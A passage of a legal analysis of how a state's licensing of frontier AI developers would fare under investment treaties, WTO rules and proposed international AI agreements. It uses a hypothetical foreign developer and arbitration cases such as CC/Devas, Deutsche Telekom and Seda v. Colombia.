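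If F failed the safety audit, A should usually win. F is not in like circumstances with developers that passed, and *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* supports deference to a reasonable safety measure. F's best chance is to challenge the procedure, for example if A changed the pass mark without notice or refused to explain the result. A needs to take more care when withdrawing an existing license. If F's failures were minor and it offered to fix them, F could cite *Tecmed v. Mexico* and argue that closing down its training was disproportionate.

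F has a much better case if A refuses it a license because D has not joined the agreement. A's own developers and those from other parties automatically meet this condition, so F could claim a breach of both national treatment and most-favored-nation treatment. It could make the second claim without borrowing terms from another treaty, by comparing its treatment with that of licensed foreign developers. A's answer that it cannot inspect F's operations in D is weaker here than at the WTO, because the investment treaty protects only what F has invested in A.

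A might also argue that F should blame its own government for staying out. That is hard to reconcile with a treaty in which A promised to protect D's investors without requiring D to join later agreements. F could add that the refusal is arbitrary, because nothing F does can change it. The expropriation claim is less certain. The discriminatory effect of the ground for refusal makes it harder for A to rely on the rule that protects good-faith regulation, but F still has to prove that the data center has lost most of its value.

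If A suspects that D's government controls F, it could object that F has no right to bring an ICSID claim, because ICSID arbitration is for disputes between a state and a foreign investor, not between two states. State ownership alone would not settle the question. In *Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen* (2017), the tribunal accepted jurisdiction over a Chinese state-owned company's claim about an airport terminal because the company had worked there as a commercial contractor. F could similarly argue that it sells AI services for profit. A would need evidence that F was acting for D in its business in A, not merely that D could influence it.

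On the merits, F's strongest claim would be that A denied it a fair procedure, as Huawei says Sweden did. A can reduce this risk by giving F a summary of the accusations and a chance to answer them. A national-treatment claim is less promising for F if A has real evidence that a foreign government controls it, since that control could be a relevant difference between F and a domestic developer. The result may also depend on whether the treaty has an essential-security clause, which many older investment treaties lack.

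## How security defenses have fared in investment arbitration

If F brings a claim under the investment treaty, A may argue that it refused the license to protect national security. The strength of that defense depends mostly on the treaty's wording. Some treaties have no security clause, some have one that a tribunal can review, and some have a self-judging one.

| Security clause | Example | Key words | What the state must show |
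|---|---|---|---|
| None | Many older treaties | None | All the conditions for necessity under customary law |
| Reviewable, looser | India–Mauritius | Action "directed to" protecting essential security | The measure really concerns an essential security interest |
| Reviewable, stricter | India–Germany | Restrictions "to the extent necessary" | The interest also required the measure |
| Self-judging | United States–Colombia | Measures the state "considers necessary" | A plausible security aim, pursued in good faith |

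There are few rulings to go on. Du cites a UN count of at least sixteen security-related investment cases, ten of them against Argentina.

### Treaties without a security clause

A state whose treaty has no security clause can still plead necessity under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The UN's International Law Commission wrote down the conditions in 2001. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state also cannot rely on necessity if it helped cause the situation, or if the obligation itself excludes the defense.

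Tribunals applied these conditions to Argentina after its economy collapsed in 2001. Several presidents resigned in quick succession, and more than half the population fell below the poverty line. The government froze the prices that foreign-owned utilities could charge, and the owners sued. In *Suez v. Argentina* (2010), the tribunal agreed that supplying water to Buenos Aires was an essential interest. It still rejected the defense because Argentina could have maintained the water supply without breaching the investors' rights, and because its own policies had contributed to the crisis. Few situations will probably meet the conditions if a collapse this severe did not.

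Several other Argentine cases arose under a treaty with the United States that does have a security clause, covering measures "necessary" for essential security. The tribunals in *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* applied the strict conditions of the customary necessity defense to this clause and ruled against Argentina. The tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) excused Argentina for the worst of the crisis, reasoning that a severe economic collapse can be as serious as a military invasion. In 2007, an ICSID committee reviewing the *CMS* award explained that a state has no treaty duties to breach if the treaty's security clause applies, whereas necessity excuses a breach already found.

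The requirement of imminent peril is a particular problem for AI. Hungary abandoned its part of a Danube dam project because it feared environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and distant to justify breaking a treaty. A would have the same difficulty if it acted on fears about what F's future models might do. It would also have to show that inspectors, model tests or a conditional license would not have been enough.

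Even without a security clause, A can still use its security concerns to argue that F was not in like circumstances with licensed developers.

### One Indian decision, two tribunals

In January 2005, Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to a company called Devas. The lease included 70 MHz of S-band spectrum, radio frequencies that can carry signals between satellites and handheld devices. Devas planned to offer broadband and audiovisual services across India.

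On February 17, 2011, the Cabinet Committee on Security decided to annul the agreement. The government announced that it needed the spectrum for defense and paramilitary forces, but also for "railways and other public utility services as well as for societal needs". Devas's Mauritian and German shareholders then brought separate claims under India's treaties with their countries.

India argued in both cases that Devas had only prepared to invest, since it had never obtained the last license it needed. Both tribunals rejected this argument. In the Mauritian case, *CC/Devas v. India*, the tribunal held in its *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (Permanent Court of Arbitration) that the missing license might reduce the damages but did not mean there was no investment. F could use this reasoning if A argued that a data center without a license for larger models was not yet an investment.

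#### *CC/Devas*: dividing the spectrum

The India–Mauritius treaty does not limit a state's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". India conceded that this wording was not self-judging. The tribunal refused the investors' request to add a requirement of necessity, because the treaty did not contain the word.

The tribunal gave India "a wide measure of deference". It described national security as the "existential core of a State" and said that investors who challenge a security decision have a heavy burden of proof. They might succeed by showing bad faith, a lack of authority, or a measure unrelated to essential security. But the tribunal required the security interest to be essential, which it took to mean indispensable.

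The majority accepted that India was protecting essential security when it reserved spectrum for defense and paramilitary forces. It did not accept this for the railways, which wanted to track trains, or for "societal needs", which an Indian witness said included remote teaching, crop forecasting and telemedicine. India also cited the country's "strategic requirements", but the tribunal found this phrase too broad because governments describe all kinds of policies as strategic.

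In its 2016 award, the majority estimated that essential security could justify taking no more than 60 percent of the spectrum. It found that India had expropriated the other 40 percent and owed compensation for it. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) adds that the majority had to consider whether the military need was genuine or a pretext for ending the contract cheaply.

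The 60 percent figure looks more like a rough judgment than a calculation. The armed forces had asked for 17.5 MHz up to 2012, another 40 MHz by 2017 and another 50 MHz by 2022, more in total than Devas had leased. The majority doubted that the government would grant all of this, and noted that the government had not allocated even the first 17.5 MHz when the satellite was launched in August 2015. One arbitrator, David Haigh, dissented because he thought India could not claim a security purpose for any of the spectrum until it had decided how to use it.

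India tried to have a Dutch court annul an award over the Devas investment, but The Hague Court of Appeal (2021) rejected the attempt.

#### *Deutsche Telekom*: rejecting the defense

The India–Germany treaty permits restrictions only "to the extent necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". As IISD explains, India therefore had to show that it had applied a prohibition or restriction, that it did so to protect essential security, and that the restriction went no further than necessary.

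The tribunal gave India some deference here too, because a government knows more than arbitrators do about the dangers it faces. India did not have to prove an emergency or show that annulling the agreement was the only option. But the measure had to be aimed principally at essential security and objectively required to protect it, and the tribunal would consider whether India had reasonable alternatives.

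India failed this test in December 2017. The tribunal accepted that military needs could be essential, but found that officials had several other reasons for ending the agreement. Newspapers had suggested Devas got the spectrum too cheaply, and the government feared a scandal. Officials also disliked the penalties Antrix would owe for late satellites. In a secret note to the prime minister, the cabinet secretary attributed the cancellation to a lack of transparency and an unfair division of risk.

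India's later conduct weakened its case further. The cabinet committee had taken the spectrum from Devas without reserving it for the military, and ministries argued about its use for almost four years. The telecommunications department kept 40 MHz in the same band and auctioned it for commercial use in October 2016. India also did not call as witnesses anyone from the defense ministry or the senior officials who had prepared the decision.

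The tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case against India found that India had breached its obligation of fair and equitable treatment. India then tried and failed to have the award set aside, according to *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2025), an article by the Swiss law firm LALIVE.

The stricter wording partly explains why India did worse against Deutsche Telekom than against the Mauritian investors. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal also saw passages of government documents that India may have withheld from the earlier tribunal, and it agreed with Haigh that India could not have been protecting a military interest while it was still deciding who should have the spectrum. India might therefore have lost under the looser clause too.

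### *Seda v. Colombia* and self-judging clauses

The trade agreement between the United States and Colombia lets each state apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A footnote adds that if a state invokes this clause in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* (2024), *Seda* was the first publicly known award on a security exception containing the words "it considers necessary".

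The investors were Americans building a luxury hotel and apartments near Medellín. They had researched the land's ownership and obtained a certificate from the attorney general's office stating that the land was not involved in criminal proceedings. In 2016, prosecutors seized the land because they suspected that earlier owners had used it to launder drug money. The investors claimed more than $255 million.

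Colombia argued that the tribunal had to dismiss the case as soon as Colombia invoked the clause, and the United States supported this argument in a submission to the tribunal. The investors answered that the clause only allowed Colombia to keep the land, and that Colombia would still have to pay for it.

In *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), an ICSID tribunal found that the words "it considers" left no doubt that the treaty's security clause was self-judging. But the tribunal thought it could still check whether Colombia had acted in good faith. It asked whether Colombia had identified a real security interest and whether the seizure being challenged could plausibly protect it, much as a WTO panel had done in the case about Russian transit restrictions.

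The tribunal said an essential security interest had to be vital to the state and concern protection from threats, though not necessarily military ones. It noted that the agreement, unlike the WTO exception for goods, does not list the circumstances in which a state may act. Colombia said it was fighting organized crime, and the tribunal accepted this as an essential security interest. It found a plausible connection between the crime and the seizure, and dismissed the case in June 2024 without awarding compensation.

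A fair criticism of the ruling is that it leaves the footnote with little purpose. The tribunal would probably have applied the same test without the footnote, but the two governments presumably added it to change something. Some Indian treaties go further and describe a state's use of the security clause as "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may review it. The *Seda* tribunal distinguished that wording from Colombia's, so A might avoid even a good-faith review under a treaty with the Indian wording.

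### Foreign ownership and *Global Telecom v. Canada*

A state can also defeat a claim through exclusions elsewhere in the treaty. Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, helped finance Wind Mobile when Canada was trying to bring new competitors into its mobile phone market. As IISD's *All claims dismissed in telecommunications case against Canada* (2020) explains, Canadian law limited Global Telecom to 20 percent of the voting shares. Its contracts let it take voting control if Canada relaxed that limit.

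In 2012, Canada lifted its foreign ownership limits for telecom companies with less than 10 percent of the market. But taking control still required approval under the Investment Canada Act, which provides for national security reviews. Global Telecom applied for approval but never got control. It brought a US$1.8 billion claim under the treaty between Canada and Egypt, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Global Telecom Holdings S.A.E. v. Government of Canada*.

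The tribunal dismissed the whole case in March 2020. It did not consider Global Telecom's national treatment claim, because the treaty let Canada exclude certain sectors from that obligation and the exclusion covered telecommunications. It rejected the other claims, including one for fair and equitable treatment, on the merits. Canada could not keep its security review entirely out of the arbitration. IAReporter's *Global Telecom Holding v. Canada award withstands annulment bids by both parties* reports that an ICSID committee later upheld both the dismissal and the tribunal's jurisdiction over the security review mechanism.

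If A's treaty with D excluded computer services from national treatment, F would lose one of its best arguments, whatever A's reason for the refusal. F could still claim that A had treated it unfairly. Global Telecom's experience also shows the risk of investing on the assumption that a government will later give permission. F would have taken a similar risk if it had built its data center in the hope of getting a license for larger models.

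### What tribunals ask

Whatever the wording, a tribunal will want to know what A was trying to protect. The best evidence is what officials wrote before the dispute began. India's lawyers could point to years of military requests for spectrum, but India's decision also mentioned the railways. If A's regulator refused F both because of state control and because domestic developers needed the computing power, a tribunal might treat the refusal as only partly about security.

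A must also connect the refusal to the danger. Under a self-judging clause, the connection only has to be plausible. Under a clause like the one in the India–Germany treaty, a tribunal could ask why A did not choose a milder measure. It would also look at A's later conduct, and if A's ministries kept using F's most powerful models after the refusal, A would have trouble explaining why private customers could not use them.

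Good faith matters under every clause, but it is hard for an investor to disprove. The investors in *Seda* argued that Colombia had not originally treated the seizure as a national security matter, but they lost. F would need stronger evidence, such as a message in which an official admits that the security concern was an excuse.

If A's defense succeeds, A normally owes F nothing from then on. The *CC/Devas* tribunal added that a state cannot use a security clause to erase earlier breaches. If A had broken promises to F for two years before identifying a security threat, F could still claim for losses from those two years.

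### If A suspects state control

Security clauses fit best when the ground is suspected control by D's government. Investment treaties usually do not require an "emergency in international relations", so A could lose to D at the WTO and still win against F in arbitration.

Under a self-judging clause, A would probably win if it credibly explained how D could use F against it. A would not have to prove that D had already done so.

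Under the looser kind of reviewable clause, A would also have a good chance if it kept other aims out of the decision. If its aims were mixed, a tribunal could follow *CC/Devas* and try to divide the refusal, for example by accepting that A had to keep F from supplying models to power companies but ordering compensation for the rest of F's business. This would be harder than dividing radio frequencies, because the same model can serve power companies and other customers.

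Under the stricter kind, A would need evidence that it had considered alternatives, such as independent directors or keeping the data center under local control. A reasonable explanation of why these would not work should be enough, since the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal did not require the state to prove that it had no other choice. But if A licensed another developer with equally close ties to D, its claim that it had to refuse F would be hard to believe.

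If the treaty has no security clause, A should concentrate on showing that it treated F fairly and had a good reason to treat F differently from domestic developers. The necessity defense would help only in an extreme case, such as if F were already assisting an attack that A could not stop in any other way.

### If F fails the safety audit

The *Seda* award suggests that dangerous technology can threaten essential security even when no hostile government is involved, as may be the case when a developer fails an audit. The threat in *Seda* was organized crime, and the tribunal's examples of essential security interests included keeping essential services working and ensuring the survival of part of the population. A model that criminals could steal and use to shut down hospitals would threaten interests of this kind.

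A's security defense would depend largely on which part of the audit F failed. If F's employees could copy a model without anyone noticing, A could describe the theft of that model as a security threat. If F had merely reported minor accidents late, the refusal would look like ordinary regulation. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal treated even disaster warnings and telemedicine as public interests that fell short of essential security. A licensing authority that audits safety, security and administration together should therefore record which failures were serious enough to justify a refusal.

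Under a self-judging clause, a serious failure should be enough, although A's claim to good faith would be weaker if it called every failed audit a security matter. Under either kind of reviewable clause, A would have to show that the failure actually affected essential security. The stricter kind would also make it harder for A to refuse F permanently if F could fix the problem in a few months. The India–Mauritius clause also covers the protection of public health. A clause like that could help A if the audit found that F's models would help someone create a disease.

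If the treaty has no security clause, the necessity defense would probably fail for lack of an imminent danger. But A is unlikely to need it, because a fair audit that applies to everyone probably does not breach the treaty.

### The same refusal under different treaties

A state can face several claims over a single decision. India's decision led to three arbitrations, brought by Devas's Mauritian shareholders, Deutsche Telekom, and Devas itself, which sued Antrix for breach of contract and won $562.5 million plus interest. The treaties and evidence differed in the two treaty cases, so the Mauritian shareholders could recover only for the share of the spectrum that India had taken for non-security purposes, while India had no security defense against Deutsche Telekom.

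Suppose A refuses licenses to F and to a developer from another country on the same day, because the same hostile government controls both. If A's treaty with D has a self-judging clause and its treaty with the other country has no security clause, A might owe the other developer a great deal but owe F nothing. If an investor from a third country owned part of F's subsidiary, it might also bring a claim under its own country's treaty with A, even if F had already lost.

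F probably could not escape a self-judging clause by using the treaty's most-favored-nation promise to borrow better terms from another treaty. The investors in *Seda* tried this and failed. A clause that begins "nothing in this agreement" qualifies every promise in the treaty, including the most-favored-nation promise.

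## Whether an AI agreement can change the legal position

The AI agreement gives A some protection when A refuses a developer from another party to the agreement, but little when A refuses F, because D never accepted the agreement. That is true even though a new treaty about AI seems a better guide to licensing than a services treaty from the 1990s.

### How later treaties affect earlier ones

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. When two states belong to both treaties, the earlier one applies between them only as far as it is compatible with the later one. When one state belongs to both and the other belongs only to the earlier treaty, the earlier treaty still governs their relations. Under Article 34, a treaty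 cannot create obligations for a state without that state's consent.

Suppose State B is a WTO member and has joined the AI agreement. If A refuses a license to a developer from B for a reason set out in the agreement, A can answer that B agreed to that reason. A cannot give this answer to D, which has not joined, and A still owes D all its duties under GATS and their investment treaty.

Even the answer to B is open to dispute, because a treaty on AI safety and a treaty on services trade may not concern the same subject. A 2006 study for the UN's International Law Commission favored a broad test, under which two treaties concern the same subject if complying with one affects compliance with the other. An AI licensing agreement would meet that test.

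Article 41 applies when some parties to a multilateral treaty want to change it among themselves. They may do so if the treaty allows it. If the treaty does not address such a change, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose, and the states making it must notify the others. A and B could therefore agree not to challenge each other's licensing decisions, which would not harm D, but they could not agree to close their markets to D's developers.

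The WTO Appellate Body has left members even less room. Guatemala challenged extra duties that Peru charged on some farm imports, and Peru replied that a free trade agreement between the two countries, which Peru had not yet ratified, let it keep them. In 2015 the Appellate Body held that the WTO agreements' own rules on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41. By that reasoning, B might win a WTO case against A over a refusal that the AI agreement expressly permits. A and B can avoid this by taking their disputes to a body under the AI agreement, as long as both still want to.

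The WTO rule on regional agreements would not help much either. GATS lets members favor one another through a services agreement only if the agreement covers a substantial range of sectors, so one about AI alone would not qualify. A broader agreement would normally have to extend its benefits to F's subsidiary too, if F had set it up under A's law and the subsidiary did substantive business in A.

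A also cannot defend its treatment of F by saying that the AI agreement required it. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tires because waste tires catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry disease. It exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban, and it cited that ruling in its defense. In 2007 the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the ban could protect health but found the exemption unjustifiable, because the Mercosur ruling had nothing to do with health. A would likewise have to show that its distinction between parties and non-parties makes people safer.

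The agreement could still serve as evidence. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body interpreted the exception for natural resources by drawing on environmental treaties that some of the disputing countries had not ratified. A could cite the AI agreement to show that many governments consider advanced models dangerous and that its audit follows a common standard. D would cite a 2006 panel ruling on genetically modified crops, in which the panel found that it did not have to take a biosafety treaty into account because the complaining countries had not ratified it. A tribunal could follow both rulings by treating the agreement as evidence of the danger but not as a source of duties for D.

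### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a certification plan in which a new International AI Organization would check whether each country had written agreed standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would deal with companies.

One model for these checks is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' measures against money laundering and puts weak performers on a "black" or "grey" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

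Companies would still need licenses at home. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country would have to license:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- AI firms that train models above a computing threshold
- data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialized chips, and their operators

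Licensed data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI firms, so a firm that lost its license would also lose its suppliers. Countries without the expertise to supervise developers could ask the international organization to monitor firms for them, while keeping the power to punish violations.

Making trade restrictions a condition of certification is optional in this plan. In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) calls this requirement "strong" enforcement. At the "basic" level, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. The strong version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others might follow until at most the basic version survived.

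Harack lists "not requiring a treaty" among the plan's advantages. This is a political advantage because governments could start without a long ratification process, but it weakens A's legal position. Without a treaty, A cannot invoke Article 30 even against B. Its trade restrictions would be only national law, and A would have to defend them against every WTO member under the existing rules.

The comparison with other industries also leaves out that GATS has special rules for aviation, shipping and finance, the three the proposal borrows from. Most-favored-nation treatment does not yet apply to international shipping, except where a member has made commitments, because negotiations on the sector never finished. Finance has a broad exception for prudential regulation. The annex on air transport excludes landing and traffic rights, so the United States faces little risk of a GATS claim when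 it bars airlines from a country with poor safety oversight. An AI regulator that copied this practice would have no such protection.

### The import bans under the rules on goods

Participating countries would bar goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The ban would reach far beyond AI developers. If a carmaker in D used F's model to design a car, A could refuse the car even if it contained no AI.

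Trager and colleagues word the ban in two ways that would have different legal effects. In one passage, the supply chains of "relevant AI products" may involve only certified countries. In another, any AI used to develop a product must have been trained in a certified country. Under the second wording, D's carmaker could keep exporting to A by switching from F's model to one trained in B. A carmaker in B that used F's model would lose access to A's market, even though B is certified. The second wording is easier to defend as a rule about AI because it does not automatically exclude everything made in D.

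GATT is stricter about such bans than GATS is about licenses. Article XI prohibits almost all import and export bans and quotas, including those a state operates through licenses, even if the state has made no specific commitment. Article XIII requires any permitted restriction to apply to like products from all countries. A ban on goods linked to uncertified countries would probably breach both articles and the most-favored-nation obligation.

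A could reply that it applies the same rule to domestic goods. GATT treats such a rule as internal regulation even if customs officers enforce it at the border, and internal regulation has to meet the national treatment test instead of the near-total ban on import restrictions. This argument is uncertain when the rule concerns how a product is made. In 1991 a GATT panel considered an American ban on Mexican tuna caught with nets that also killed dolphins. It treated the ban as an import restriction because the rule regulated fishing and not tuna as a product. GATT members never adopted the report, and later cases have not fully settled the question.

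The answer may depend on whether the product contains the AI. If F's model steers the car, the model is part of the product and A can regulate it much as it regulates brakes. If engineers used the model only to design the door handles, the finished car may be identical to one designed without it. D could then argue that the two cars are like products and that A is really regulating what happens in D.

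Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. They rely mainly on the exceptions for safety, health and essential security, which they say can arguably cover production methods. The final ruling on shrimp supports them on production methods, since it upheld a US rule about fishing nets. But their legal appendix does not discuss Article XI, and it treats the security exception as more readily available than WTO panels do.

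They also think it likely that the restrictions would pass the necessity test, provided they effectively reduce risks from AI. That condition is hard to meet for most goods. Keeping F's model out of a power company's control room directly reduces a danger in A, but refusing a car whose handles the same model designed reduces risk only indirectly, by cutting F's income and putting pressure on D. GATT also has no public-order exception, so A would have to rely mostly on the exception for life and health. A narrower ban on products that contain an unlicensed model would be easier to justify.

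The appendix's other argument relies on the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. The agreement presumes that a product rule serving an aim such as safety or national security is no more restrictive than necessary if it is based on a relevant international standard. Trager and colleagues suggest that their new organization could write those standards. As under GATS, however, the standards would count only if the organization were open to every WTO member. In a later tuna dispute, the WTO Appellate Body refused in 2012 to recognize a dolphin protection program as an international standards body because new countries could join only by invitation. Even an open organization's standards would not excuse discrimination.

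F's own case is about services, but the bans would give D many more grounds for complaint, and more exporters would urge it to complain.

### Two proposals to limit AI training

Other proposed agreements also treat non-parties differently, but include little about trade law. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties would presumptively refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-parties, while chip sales between parties would presumptively be approved. Parties would also need authorization to sell non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometer or newer technology, which include many chips for ordinary electronics. The commentary suggests that parties could go further by stopping non-parties from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

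These rules would restrict exports through licenses, which GATT Article XI also covers. They would also favor parties over non-parties, much as China says American chip controls favor other countries over China. Under the draft, China and the United States would jointly lead the system that treats non-parties this way. To use the WTO security exception, the parties would need to prove an emergency or a close connection with military supply.

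If a state appeared to be developing superintelligence, the draft would let parties use trade restrictions, sanctions and eventually force. Parties would promise not to retaliate against other parties' measured "protective actions", but that promise would not bind non-parties. A party that withdrew would become a non-party after 12 months and have to give up its large chip clusters. The draft's 15 articles do not mention the WTO or investment treaties, though its commentary cites GATT as an example of a treaty that another one replaced.

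*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends that such an agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and let a party withdraw on four months' notice. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China sign, that some states with a weaker but real ability to develop frontier AI stay out, and that the signatories press them to join. The notice period is short so that signatories can respond if an outsider starts building a data center large enough to catch up.

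Finke does not discuss trade law, but the timing would matter to companies. Suppose B withdraws and A licenses only developers from parties. After four months, a developer from B could lose its license even though nothing about its models or security had changed. The developer would have a strong claim under any investment treaty between A and B. The 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the developer more time to adjust but would not remove the discrimination.

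### Ways to change the rules

Governments can accommodate an AI agreement within trade and investment law in several ways, but the ways that are easiest to adopt protect A the least against D.

| Tool | Precedent | Votes or consents needed | What it would not cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO waiver | Kimberley diamond scheme | Three quarters of WTO members, and consensus in practice | Claims under investment treaties and regional agreements |
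| Trade limits on non-parties | Montreal Protocol | Only the parties to the AI agreement | Any claim by D or F |
| Clause giving one treaty priority | NAFTA Article 104 | Every party to the treaty that gives way | Claims under other treaties |
| Sector carve-out | GATS rules on financial services | Two thirds of WTO members, or all of them if it limits most-favored-nation treatment | Claims over goods or under investment treaties |
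| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1540 | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Measures that the Council did not require |
| Amendment or joint interpretation of an investment treaty | NAFTA interpretation of 2001 | Both A and D | WTO claims |

#### A WTO waiver

The Kimberley Process began in 2003 to stop armed groups from financing wars with rough diamonds. Participating countries certify their exports and trade rough diamonds only with each other. As in the plan to certify AI jurisdictions, a trader in a country outside the scheme cannot qualify on its own. Eleven WTO members asked for a waiver, and in May 2003 the WTO exempted their measures under the scheme from the GATT rules on most-favored-nation treatment and quotas. The stated purpose was legal certainty, and the decision did not settle whether the members needed a waiver. WTO members have extended it several times.

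A waiver for F's case would have to cover GATS, as the one WTO members granted in 2011 did. That waiver let countries favor services from the poorest states despite the most-favored-nation rule. Votes for an AI waiver would be harder to get. If the signatories were NATO's members and China, as Finke assumes, they would make up about a fifth of the WTO. Members also try to reach consensus before they vote, so D could object at that stage. A waiver must have an end date, and the WTO holds annual reviews of any that last more than a year, so a waiver would suit a five-year agreement better than a permanent one.

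#### Trade limits on non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires its parties to ban trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. It could take effect once ratified by 11 states that accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. No WTO member has brought a case against the bans. That is encouraging for an AI agreement, but it is weak evidence that the bans are legal. Almost every country joined the protocol (Finke counts 197 ratifications and no withdrawals), so few had reason to bring a case.

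Under the protocol, a state that has not joined can still trade if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls. A similar rule in an AI agreement would benefit F if D supervised its developers properly but stayed out of the agreement for other reasons.

The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Tracing AI through a supply chain would probably be harder, since a designer can consult a model without leaving any sign in the product.

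#### A clause giving one treaty priority

Under Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), trade obligations in listed environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, prevailed over NAFTA. If a government could meet the environmental obligation in several equally effective and reasonably available ways, it had to choose the one that conflicted least with NAFTA.

*S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000) shows the limits of such a clause. Canada had stopped exports of toxic waste that an American company wanted to treat in Ohio, and it cited the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, one of the treaties listed in Article 104. The tribunal ruled against Canada. The clause did not yet cover the Basel Convention because the United States had not ratified it, and the tribunal added that even if the clause had applied, Canada would still have had to choose the measure least inconsistent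 with NAFTA.

A and D could put a similar clause in a trade agreement between them. D might accept one that protects ordinary safety audits but is unlikely to accept one that lets A exclude D's companies. If A and B put a priority clause in the AI agreement and D is not a party, the clause would not affect D's rights.

#### A carve-out for AI

The GATS annex on financial services lets members take measures for "prudential reasons", such as protecting depositors or keeping the financial system stable. It has no necessity test, so a regulator does not have to show that milder measures would fail. But a member may not use the annex to avoid its commitments, and the panel in *Argentina – Financial Services* required a rational connection between the measure and the prudential reason.

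A similar annex for AI safety would help A more with the failed audit than with D's absence from the agreement, since A would still need to connect that absence with safety. Unlike the financial annex, which was part of the original GATS, an AI annex would be an amendment. Most GATS amendments take effect once two thirds of members accept them, but only for those that accept, so D could keep its existing rights by not accepting. An amendment to the most-favored-nation rule requires acceptance by every member.

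#### A Security Council resolution

A binding UN Security Council resolution is the only tool in the table that could override D's trade and investment rights without D's consent. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. The Council's Resolution 1540 (2004) required all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. The Council could similarly require every state to license AI developers.

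This would protect A only for what the Council required. If the resolution required states to audit developers, A could not use it to justify refusing F on the ground that D had not joined a separate agreement. Any of the five permanent members could veto the resolution, including the United States and China, where most leading developers are. D could therefore block it if D were a permanent member or had a close ally among them.

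#### Changes to investment treaties

A and D can amend their investment treaty or agree on how tribunals should read it. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments issued a binding interpretation that limited fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law. This interpretation helped governments in later cases, although the tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* said it looked more like an amendment. A and D could agree, for example, that a published safety audit does not breach fair and equitable treatment if the procedure is fair.

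They could also exclude AI licensing from investor arbitration, as the CPTPP lets a party do for its tobacco-control measures. D might agree to this if it planned to license foreign developers too.

If D refuses, A could terminate the treaty, but most investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after termination. F's data center would keep its protection for longer than its chips are likely to be useful. Parties to the AI agreement could solve this problem more easily among themselves. In 2020, 23 EU countries agreed to end the investment treaties between them and to cancel the clauses that would have extended protection after termination.

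### Redrafting the license for Firm F

Since D can block or ignore most of these tools, A would do better to write a license that needs less protection. A redrafted law might contain these rules:

1. Any developer may apply, wherever it comes from and whether or not its home state has joined the agreement.
2. Every applicant takes the same audit and lets inspectors visit the sites where it trains the models it wants to supply in A.
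3. A accepts an audit by any foreign regulator that meets published standards. If no such regulator has audited the applicant, A does so itself.
4. A gives written reasons for a refusal, allows time to correct faults, and provides an appeal to an independent body.
5. A developer that was operating lawfully when the law took effect may continue for 18 months under interim safety conditions while it applies.

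The first rule bars A from refusing D's companies a license on the ground that D is not a party to the agreement. This also removes the claims that A imposes a zero quota on those companies and favors its own developers.

The inspection rule could still exclude F if D's law forbids foreign inspectors. D would call this the old condition in a new form, but A would have a better answer than before because it would be asking for access to particular sites, not D's signature. A should also license F's data center and its online sales separately. Then, if D blocks inspections at home, A can still inspect the data center and let F train models there, which would avoid the investment claim that A is most likely to lose.

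The third rule follows the Montreal Protocol's treatment of non-parties that comply. It also lets D's regulator gain recognition without D joining the agreement. If D lacked a capable regulator, the international organization that Trager and colleagues propose could audit F at D's request. Their plan does not let a company request an audit itself, but the agreement's drafters could add that option.

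Trager and colleagues recognize that monitoring firms in other countries has drawbacks. It would probably be controversial as an extension of one state's law into another, and it could make certification less attractive. If F can get a license without D's help, D has less reason to join. A's version would still give governments some reasons to join, such as a say in writing the standards and cheaper, faster approval for their developers, but it is hard to predict whether these would be enough. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on much heavier pressure because it assumes that a single state outside the agreement could endanger everyone.

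The appeal would matter most if A refused F a licence because it suspected that D's government controlled F. A security-cleared judge could hear the appeal. The law could also require every applicant to disclose whether any government can direct its work. If A made such refusals under a separate security power, a disputed decision would not cast doubt on the whole licensing system.

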